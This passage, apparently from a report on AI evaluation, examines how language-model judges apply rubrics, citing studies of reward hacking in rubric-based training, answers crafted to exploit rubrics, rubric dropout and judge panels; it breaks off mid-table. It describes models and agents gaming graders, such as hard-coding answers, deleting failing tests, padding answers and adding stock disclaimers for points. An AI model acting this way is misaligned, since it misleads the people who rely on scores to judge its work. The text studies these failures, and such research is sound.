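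### A judge that noticed a failure and passed it

In 2026 a researcher on an AI safety project reviewed thirty of a judge's verdicts by hand. In one case, a model had answered a question about one subject by discussing another. The judge's guidelines were to look for false claims about the subject of the question. The judge correctly wrote that the answer failed to address the question, then noted that it made no claims about the right subject and passed it.

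The judge had described the failure accurately, so a lack of understanding cannot explain this verdict. The researcher could have added a line about irrelevant answers to the guidelines, but thought this would only push the problem down a level and perhaps make it harder to detect. Whoever writes the guidelines must either list every exception in advance or let the judge decide when to make one.

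The researcher also acknowledged that the verdict was not clearly wrong. The judge was right to pass the irrelevant answer if the evaluation was meant to count false statements, since the answer contained none, but should have failed it if the evaluation was meant to count bad answers. The judge could describe the answer but didn't have enough information to tell which of these the evaluation was meant to count.

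The researcher also argued that a judge's leaning skews the failure rate it reports in a predictable direction. A judge that leans towards the letter misses violations of the spirit, so its rate is a lower bound on the true rate. A judge that leans towards the spirit overcounts, so its rate is an upper bound. If this were generally right, a developer could run one judge of each kind and know that the true rate lay between their results.

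A judge that applies a rule literally can report too many violations or too few, because the rule's text can forbid too much or too little. Let a be the share of cases that break only the text, b the share that defeat only the purpose, and c the share that do both. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rule's author cares only about the purpose. The true violation rate is then b + c, while a perfectly literal judge reports a + c. It reports too few violations if b is larger than a, and too many if a is larger than b.

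Suppose a developer checks 100 runs of a coding agent under the instruction "all tests must pass; do not edit the tests". In each version below, six runs delete a failing test, which violates the instruction's wording and defeats its purpose.

| | Hard-coded the answers (purpose only) | Corrected a wrong test (text only) | Deleted a test (both) | True violations | Literal judge's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
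| Hard-coding is more common | 10 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Corrections are more common | 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The lower bound holds in the top row but not in the bottom one. The researcher could reasonably assume it because the guidelines in that case covered only false claims and were much more likely to miss bad answers than to wrongly flag good ones.

The reported rate isn't a safe upper bound either, because a judge that too readily finds good reasons for breaking a rule would report too few violations. The meta-judge in the shipping example made this mistake when it approved the change to a price that the developer had set deliberately.

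The researcher's main point still holds after these corrections. A judge that leans towards the letter or the spirit errs in a consistent direction on each kind of case, so a developer cannot remove the errors by collecting more verdicts from it.

### How far judges follow their rubrics

One passed answer might suggest that judges stick too closely to their instructions. Larger studies have found that rubrics often have surprisingly little influence.

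In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judges different amounts of instruction and compared their scores with human ratings. The ratings came from eight datasets and covered 34 criteria, such as fluency, completeness and surprise. At the lowest level, judges had only to rate how good a text was. At the next, they were given the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", without a definition. The full rubric added a definition and a description of each score from 1 to 5.

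Naming the criterion helped most judges. Defining it often added little:

| Judge | General request | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

*Correlation between judges' scores and human ratings, averaged over criteria.*

The researchers also tried a method with no instructions. They used each text's perplexity, which is roughly how hard its wording is for a model to predict, as a quality score. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 when they prompted the model for a score. A judge that rates a text highly may therefore be responding partly to how closely the text resembles the judge's training data.

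These results support the objection to premise 2 up to a point. GPT-4 Turbo judged as well with just the word "logicality" as with a page of explanation, presumably because its training had already taught it what people mean by such words. But the results do not show that it would follow a rubric that used a word in an unusual way. When a definition matches what a reader would have assumed anyway, a judge that ignores it gives the same scores as one that reads it carefully. Full rubrics helped more on two collections of creative stories, where some of the criteria were unusual. On one, the correlation rose from 0.273 when the judge was given only the criterion's name to 0.340 with the full rubric.

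Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the rubric. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user requests. For each request, a judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers looked for weights that would best predict the overall verdict o from the five scores f₁ to f₅:

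o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

The β terms are the weights, and ε is the part of the verdict that the scores don't predict. The researchers also tried a more flexible formula that included squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever fitted better. If the judge reached its verdict by adding up the scores, ε would be close to zero.

The five scores often left much of the variation in verdicts unexplained: 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons before answering. DeepSeek-R1-32B left 71% unexplained with reasoning and about 90% without it. The scores were also hard to tell apart. Most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93, so a judge that rated an answer higher on style usually rated it higher on correctness too.

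Some of the unexplained variation may come from judges following their instructions. The prompt told them to consider how much each criterion mattered for the request, and a formula with fixed weights would not fit a judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in poetry. But when the five scores are almost the same, changing the weights hardly changes the total, so this probably explains only a small part of the variation.

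Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, and newer judges may follow rubrics more closely. Even with better models, the results would be hard to interpret, because following a rubric is not the same as agreeing with the intent behind it. A judge that marks down a dangerous answer for a danger the rubric omitted departs from the rubric but does what the rubric's author wanted. A judge that marks down a correct answer because its style is unfamiliar also departs from the rubric, but without serving the author's intent. The unexplained share in Feuer and colleagues' analysis includes both kinds of departure, along with plain inconsistency.

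### Terms with several reasonable readings

The objection to premise 2 has so far assumed that there is one correct reading for the judge to know. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss cases where a word has several legitimate interpretations. They call it *ambiguity collapse* when a language model picks one interpretation and answers as if it were the only one.

Their legal example is an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, one of the judges, asked a language model, which answered that the installation could count, although other prompts produced the opposite answer. A court would normally compare the possible meanings and give reasons for its choice, which lawyers could then challenge. The model also chose a meaning, but its answer presented that choice as a fact about English.

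AI judges make the same kind of choice when they apply broad principles. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a panel of models applied the rules Anthropic wrote for training its own models. On a rule about what benefits humanity, the panel disagreed in 85% of scenarios. The experimenters treated such disagreement as a fault and looked for ways to make the rules more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, think the disagreement reflects real differences among defensible moral views. They add that agreement among the models might have been worse, because it would have hidden the choice.

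The experiments on text and purpose suggest one way this hiding happens. When people read the same story about a rule, their ratings varied fairly widely, with an average standard deviation of 1.16 points. The standard deviation across repeated runs of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o was only about half that, even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted the models' settings to match the human spread as closely as possible. A developer who ran either model several times on a case that divides people could easily take its consistency as a sign that the case has a clear answer.

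Developers can use a model's inconsistency to find such cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system for moderating online content in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people responsible for the policy, who can decide what they meant. The system misses an ambiguity if the model interprets every paraphrase the same way, because the verdicts then match and nobody learns that another reading was possible.

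More training cannot teach a judge how a rule's author resolves a conflict between aims if the author has not yet chosen between them, as in Hart's example of the toy car. It can only make the judge better at predicting what the author would choose, or at recognising that the author needs to choose.

### The weight of letter and spirit

Where the author does have a definite purpose in mind, a judge still has to decide how much the purpose should count against the words. Models that respond to both can balance them very differently. In the time-pressure experiment, Nunes and colleagues recorded how often two models said that someone had broken a rule after a reminder to reflect for 15 seconds:

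| | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Broke only the text | 98% | 70% |
| Defeated only the purpose | 24% | 49% |

Both models had the same rules and statements of purpose. Claude 3 Opus treated almost every breach of the text as a violation and usually excused people who had followed it. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more willing to excuse people who had broken the text and to find violations by people who had followed it. Two models with these tendencies, judging the coding agents, could easily disagree about the corrected price and the hard-coded answers, even if both fully understood what the tests were for.

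Copying people would not settle which balance is right, because people change theirs depending on how long they have to think. No single balance suits every rule, either. The developer in the shipping example would want a judge to let an agent correct a plainly wrong price. The same developer might want a ban on deleting customer records to be read strictly, with no exceptions even for records that an agent has good reason to think are useless, because one mistake could do so much harm.

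A developer can put this in the rubric, for example by telling the judge to approve a change that breaks the words of a rule if it clearly serves the purpose and the agent reports it. That would cover the corrected price, but also give the judge another vague phrase to interpret, "clearly serves". If the developer leaves it out, the judge uses whatever balance its training produced, which the developer did not choose and may not know about.

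Premise 2 therefore holds, but in a weaker form than the regress argument might suggest. Training teaches a judge what rules are for, which can make the specification gap much smaller than one would expect from the wording of a short rubric. But training does not supply private facts such as the customer's contract, or determine how strictly the author wants a particular rule applied. Someone has to specify both, and that specification can also be incomplete.

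## Two places where intent is lost: the rubric and the reading of it

A judge can depart from the intent behind a rubric by misreading the rubric or by correctly applying one that is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the rubric for the shipping program requires code that works for any parcel. A judge that passes the hard-coded version because its three prices are right has misread the rubric. If the rubric requires only that the three prices are right, a judge that passes that version has read the rubric correctly, and the fault is in the rubric.

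Let I(x) be the score that the author would give a piece of work x, S(x) the score it would get from a perfect application of the rubric, and J(x) the judge's score. Then

J(x) − I(x) = [J(x) − S(x)] + [S(x) − I(x)]

J(x) − S(x) is the *reading error*, and S(x) − I(x) is the *rubric error*. Nobody can observe S or I directly, so measuring these errors requires a stand-in for each. In their experiments on rubric-based training, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of stronger models for both. The panel stood in for S by applying the same rubrics as the training judge, and later for I by comparing answers without the rubrics.

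### Credit that a better reader would refuse

The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, 19,806 science questions. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k in a question's rubric, and let g_k be 1 if the judge marked the criterion as true of the answer and 0 if not. The reward was

R = (Σ w_k g_k over positive weights + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) over negative weights) / Σ |w_k|

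Positive weights are for things an answer should do, and negative weights are for things it should avoid. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so the reward was the total weight of the criteria the judge marked as met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If a rubric had three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that missed only the one weighted 3 would get 0.7.

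In each subject, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same grading instructions as the training judge but no influence on the training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

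Every 25 training steps, the researchers ran the model on 300 test questions and looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. The *exploitation rate* is the share of new credits, by weight, that were incorrect:

E = Σ w N U / Σ w N

N is 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, and U is 1 if the panel unanimously rejected the criterion and 0 otherwise. Restricting the measure to new credits shows what the model is learning at that point in training.

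| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A judge that agrees with the panel on 92% of criteria can still have up to a fifth of its new medical credits rejected, because the untrained model met only about 29% of the criteria. Out of every 100 medical criteria, the strong judge wrongly credited about 5 and wrongly rejected about 3, so about 5 of its 31 credits, or 16%, were undeserved before training began. The same arithmetic gives about 31% for the weak judge. The starting rates in medicine therefore mostly reflect the judges' ordinary mistakes, while the rise from 39% to 65% reflects what the model learned from the weak judge's mistakes. Versions of the model with two and four times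 as many parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

Training with the weak judge still improved the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

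The researchers sorted 53,447 incorrect credits by type. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as listing two items when three were required. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one model's blind spots. But both judges are OpenAI models, so shared weaknesses could also explain the similar proportions.

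The panel is only a stand-in for a perfect reader. The researchers measured how well the panel members and both judges agreed with medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, while the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. This supports treating the panel as a better reader than the weak judge. But the strong judge scored about 80 in both subjects, as high as the panel members, so there is little reason to assume the panel was right whenever it disagreed with the strong judge. Some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes.

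Running three leading models on every criterion is also expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign in the trained model itself. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to give the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as the model learned to write such answers without being shown the rubric. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training.

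### When a well-read rubric favours worse answers

To look for rubric error, the researchers compared the original model with the one that the strong judge had trained in medicine. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

The panel models also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

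| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The reversal comes from what the judges had to judge by, not from a difference in ability, because the same models produced both results. The trained model had improved on its rubrics, but its answers had become more complete at the expense of nearly everything else and had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

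The judges without the rubric did have other written instructions, which complicates the comparison. Their prompt defined the five qualities in the table and instructed them to pay special attention to factual errors. It explicitly penalised padding by requiring that a long list with several mistakes score below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The experiment therefore compared a detailed specification for each question with a general one for all medical answers. The general one also rated factual correctness by the number of false claims, so a longer answer could lose points even if the same proportion of its claims was true. There is some evidence that this happened, since the model made more false claims as it met more of the criteria that required content, but its error rate hardly changed.

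The reversal was weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers had lengthened less. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model on about 57% of the questions with a clear winner, and overall quality fell by an average of 0.24 points.

### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics rewarded adding material and did little to discourage mistakes or padding. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. A typical one rewarded stating that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%.

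During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to any answer whatever the patient's situation. The share of these criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

A rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be misleading or tedious. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks only for the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks.

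This evidence is correlational. The model's answers became longer and worse as it learned to meet inclusion criteria, but the researchers did not train another model on more balanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear. They also ran each training configuration only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments that changed one part of the training at a time. They used Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, and measured coverage and appropriateness on medical questions. Coverage was the score on detailed HealthBench rubrics similar to those used in training. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria, not used in training, that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

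| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if all in a group hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the answer | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Ordinary training halved the appropriateness of the model's answers. In one case the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", and the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone does not explain the decline. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

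How the scores are combined is therefore also part of the specification. When a judge adds up separate criteria, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points by meeting several easy criteria. The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

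The paper goes too far in concluding that the medical criteria are not to blame. About two-thirds of the loss remained after the grouping, and nothing in the original criteria penalised a needless high-risk test. In a comparison across subjects, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue. It rose by 16 points in creative and other writing, so training on an incomplete rubric does not always make answers worse.

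### How selection magnifies an error

In each of these experiments, a judge that was reasonably accurate on ordinary answers became a poor guide to the answers it had helped to train. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by dividing a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

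Bias is a consistent preference for features that do not make an answer better, such as flattery or length. Noise is random variation. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias part of the score while true quality stays level or falls. Wang and colleagues focus on the judge's own preferences, but a rubric that rewards padding has the same effect on the score, so bias here can include any consistent error in the rubric or in the reading of it.

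Suppose a coding agent writes n programs and a judge picks the one with the highest score. The quality of honest programs is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the judge scores them correctly. One program in a hundred uses a trick that the judge mistakes for outstanding work. Its true quality is 0, but the judge's bias adds 12 to its score, so it outscores every honest program. For simplicity, the scores have no noise.

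The chance that at least one of the n programs uses the trick is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The judge picks a trick program whenever there is one, and otherwise picks the best honest program, whose quality averages 10n/(n + 1).

| Programs to choose from | Chance that the judge picks a trick | Average score of its pick | Average true quality of its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.4 | 8.2 |
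| 100 | 63% | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The judge is the same in every row, and it is wrong about only one program in a hundred. Choosing from ten programs works clearly better than taking one, because the judge usually picks a good honest program. When it chooses from a hundred, it usually picks one that uses the trick. A developer who saw only the scores would think the programs were still improving.

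Reinforcement learning favours the trick in the same way, although it does not pick a single winner. The specification gap may therefore cover 1% of the programs an agent would ordinarily write but nearly all of those it writes after training.

Selection does not have to end this way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score made up of true quality and an independent error, both of which follow a bell curve. Each extra point of score then brings an average gain in true quality of

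Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the variance of quality is 4 and the variance of the error is 1, each extra point of score corresponds to 0.8 extra points of quality, no matter how strongly we select for high scores. The score rises more than quality does, but quality never falls. The trick in the table is harmful because it is rare and its error is very large. Errors that large would be almost impossible if they followed a bell curve of modest width.

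Gao and colleagues also measured what happens in practice, well before rubrics became a common source of reward. They studied reward models, which learn to score answers from examples of which answer people prefer and have no written criteria. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones learned from its preferences. As the researchers selected more strongly for a small model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. For picking the best of n answers, the curve was close to

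R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would usually write, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

More data helps only slowly, though. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the amount of useful optimisation grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data, so each tenfold increase in data allows the same fixed amount of further optimisation.

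### Which biases a model finds first

In ordinary training, nobody can tell how much of a score reflects quality and how much reflects bias. Wang and colleagues addressed this by adding a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer on its rubric. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, and the model in training received only the total. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout.

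The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, one in following instructions and one from HealthBench. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It began at very different times:

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
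| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. On both sets of tasks, the model took longer to find a bias when the ratio was lower. A likely explanation is that training reinforces whatever good answers have in common, including features that don't make them better. For example, a model that rarely praises itself in its better answers takes longer to find the judge's bias toward self-praise.

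Of the two runs without hacking, one rewarded blessings in the instruction tasks and the other rewarded a fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were so rare that the model hardly ever tried them. The fixed layout also spread slowly once the model had found it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced that layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

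Six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general law, but the pattern should worry anyone who validates a judge on ordinary answers. If a judge prefers a feature that good answers usually have, its verdicts will look accurate before training, because the preference usually favors the right answer. In these runs, the model also exploited that kind of bias soonest.

The damage varied with the planted bias. Training on HealthBench without one raised the model's score there from 42.8 to 47.4. The score still rose slightly with a bonus for particular words (to 44.4) or for blessings (to 43.2), but it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

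### Rubrics that language models write

Hiring experts to write rubrics is expensive, so developers often have a language model write them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well such rubrics withstand deliberate exploitation. They collected 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem.

One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. A rubric written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave full credit on prevention for the answer "0.0%" because there were no trials. An answer giving this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that said the evidence gave no probability scored 36. The judge applied the rubric as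 written, but the rubric treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect.

For each task, a model wrote a rubric from the question and the evidence. A second model, Claude Opus 5, read the rubric and tried to write a high-scoring answer, and a third scored this answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checked its own answer against a certificate, the researchers' list of what an honest answer to that task may and may not claim. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

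Eleven models wrote rubrics for the same 150 tasks. The best had 8% of its rubrics exploited and the worst 26%. On 45 tasks the researchers had selected for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks, which shows that a rubric can block the attacks. But the certificates already identified the trap in each task, whereas an ordinary author would have to notice it.

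A general warning was only partly effective. The researchers told three models to make sure their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence. On the difficult tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it would not have remained so after correcting for three comparisons.

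The exact rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics and the answers written to exploit them, and changed only the model that compared the answers with the certificates. The share of rubrics judged to have been exploited was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The certificates had gaps too. An early one, for a question about whether vitamin D reduces mortality, ruled out an unjustified yes but counted a confident no as honest. They had to rewrite the standard they were using to find faults in rubrics.

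### Hiding part of the rubric during training

If a model learns to exploit particular criteria, one remedy is to make those criteria a less reliable source of reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares rubric exploitation to overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the general pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard treatment for overfitting by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stayed fair.

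Suppose criteria are removed at random, half of them on average. One answer leads its rivals by six points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six criteria. After the removal, both lead by three points on average, but the first lead is either six or zero, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of only about 1.2. The model therefore gets a steadier signal from general improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works and have not shown that it is the cause.

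They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, to check the results on questions from other sources. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Removing about half the criteria gave better results late in training:

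| 8-billion-parameter model, steps 400 to 600 | No dropout | About half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine: criteria credited only by the training judge | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science: stronger judge's score | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science: criteria credited only by the training judge | 37.3% | 29.5% |

The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, with a smaller model. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria generally worked best, and removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none. A rival method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

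Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peaks were about the same, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would gain much less from dropout.

Random removal also cannot add a criterion that was never in the rubric. If no criterion penalises padding, no subset of the criteria will either. The measured benefit was mainly that the model exploited a weak judge's reading errors less, and the stronger judge also marked answers against rubrics. Rewriting the rubric, by contrast, can add what its author left out.

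### What a better judge repairs

A better judge reduces reading errors. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak judge with the strong one stopped the exploitation rate from climbing and preserved the gains on HealthBench. The answers also improved according to judges without the rubric, with the loss in overall quality shrinking from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Much of the damage that might be blamed on the rubric came from the weak judge misreading it.

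Better reading cannot remove the remaining rubric error. The strong judge was instructed to decide only whether each criterion was met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that were. A judge that noticed five paragraphs of padding had nowhere to record it. More careful reading could even make some cases worse. A careless judge might have withheld the full marks that the rubric required for the ivermectin answer.

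The panel models could tell that the longer medical answers were worse, and they reported it when their instructions asked about overall quality, so the judge's ability was not always the problem. A developer can recover some of the lost intent by asking a capable judge a broader question, but the verdict then depends more on the judge's own priorities. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's answers in about 1% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in about 90%. At least one of these models would have been a poor substitute for the rubric's author, but a developer could not tell which from the verdicts alone.

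## Several judges voting on the same case

If two capable models can disagree almost completely about the same science answers, a developer has good reason not to rely on either alone. A common remedy is a *panel*, in which several judges each give a verdict on the same case and a rule such as majority vote combines them. Developers hope that when one judge makes a mistake, the others will outvote it.

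### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, and that chance must be greater than one half. The voters must also be independent, so that learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right grows with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

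With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right, plus 0.441 for exactly two). The majority of nine such judges would be right 90% of the time, and the majority of 25 would be right 98% of the time.

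Judges can violate the independence condition without ever communicating. They may all see the same misleading evidence, or have learned the same misconception. Suppose that each judge is right 75% of the time in nine cases out of ten, but the tenth case contains something misleading that cuts this to 25%. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the panel improves much less:

| Number of judges | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, one case in ten misleading |
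|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Limit for very large panels | 100% | 90% |

On the misleading cases, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong than a single judge. A later version of the theorem allows for such cases. In that version, as the panel grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the share in which they favour neither.

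The customer's contract in the shipping example is a misleading circumstance of this kind. No judge can see the contract, so a vote among a hundred judges would be about as likely to approve the "correction" as a single judge would.

### The effective number of votes

A simple formula measures how much information a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. Let eᵢ be 1 if judge i gets a case wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose that all n judges have the same error rate, so each eᵢ has the same variance v, and that every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. The average of the n errors then has variance

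(nv + n(n − 1)ρv) / n² = (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average error of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges whose average would be as steady as the panel's. For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, m is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As n grows, the last term disappears and the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.391, the ceiling is about 2.6:

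| Judges on the panel | Effective votes if ρ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

Real judges differ in their error rates, and some pairs are more alike than others. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) applies the formula to a larger panel and notes that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances only if all the judges' errors have equal variance. The formula also describes an average rather than a majority vote.

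### Nine judges worth about two

The correlation of 0.391 comes from an experiment in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In two, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

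Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another on easy, medium and hard questions. Kohli then simulated the votes, drawing each judge's separately at those rates, to find out how well a panel of independent judges would do.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Panel | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
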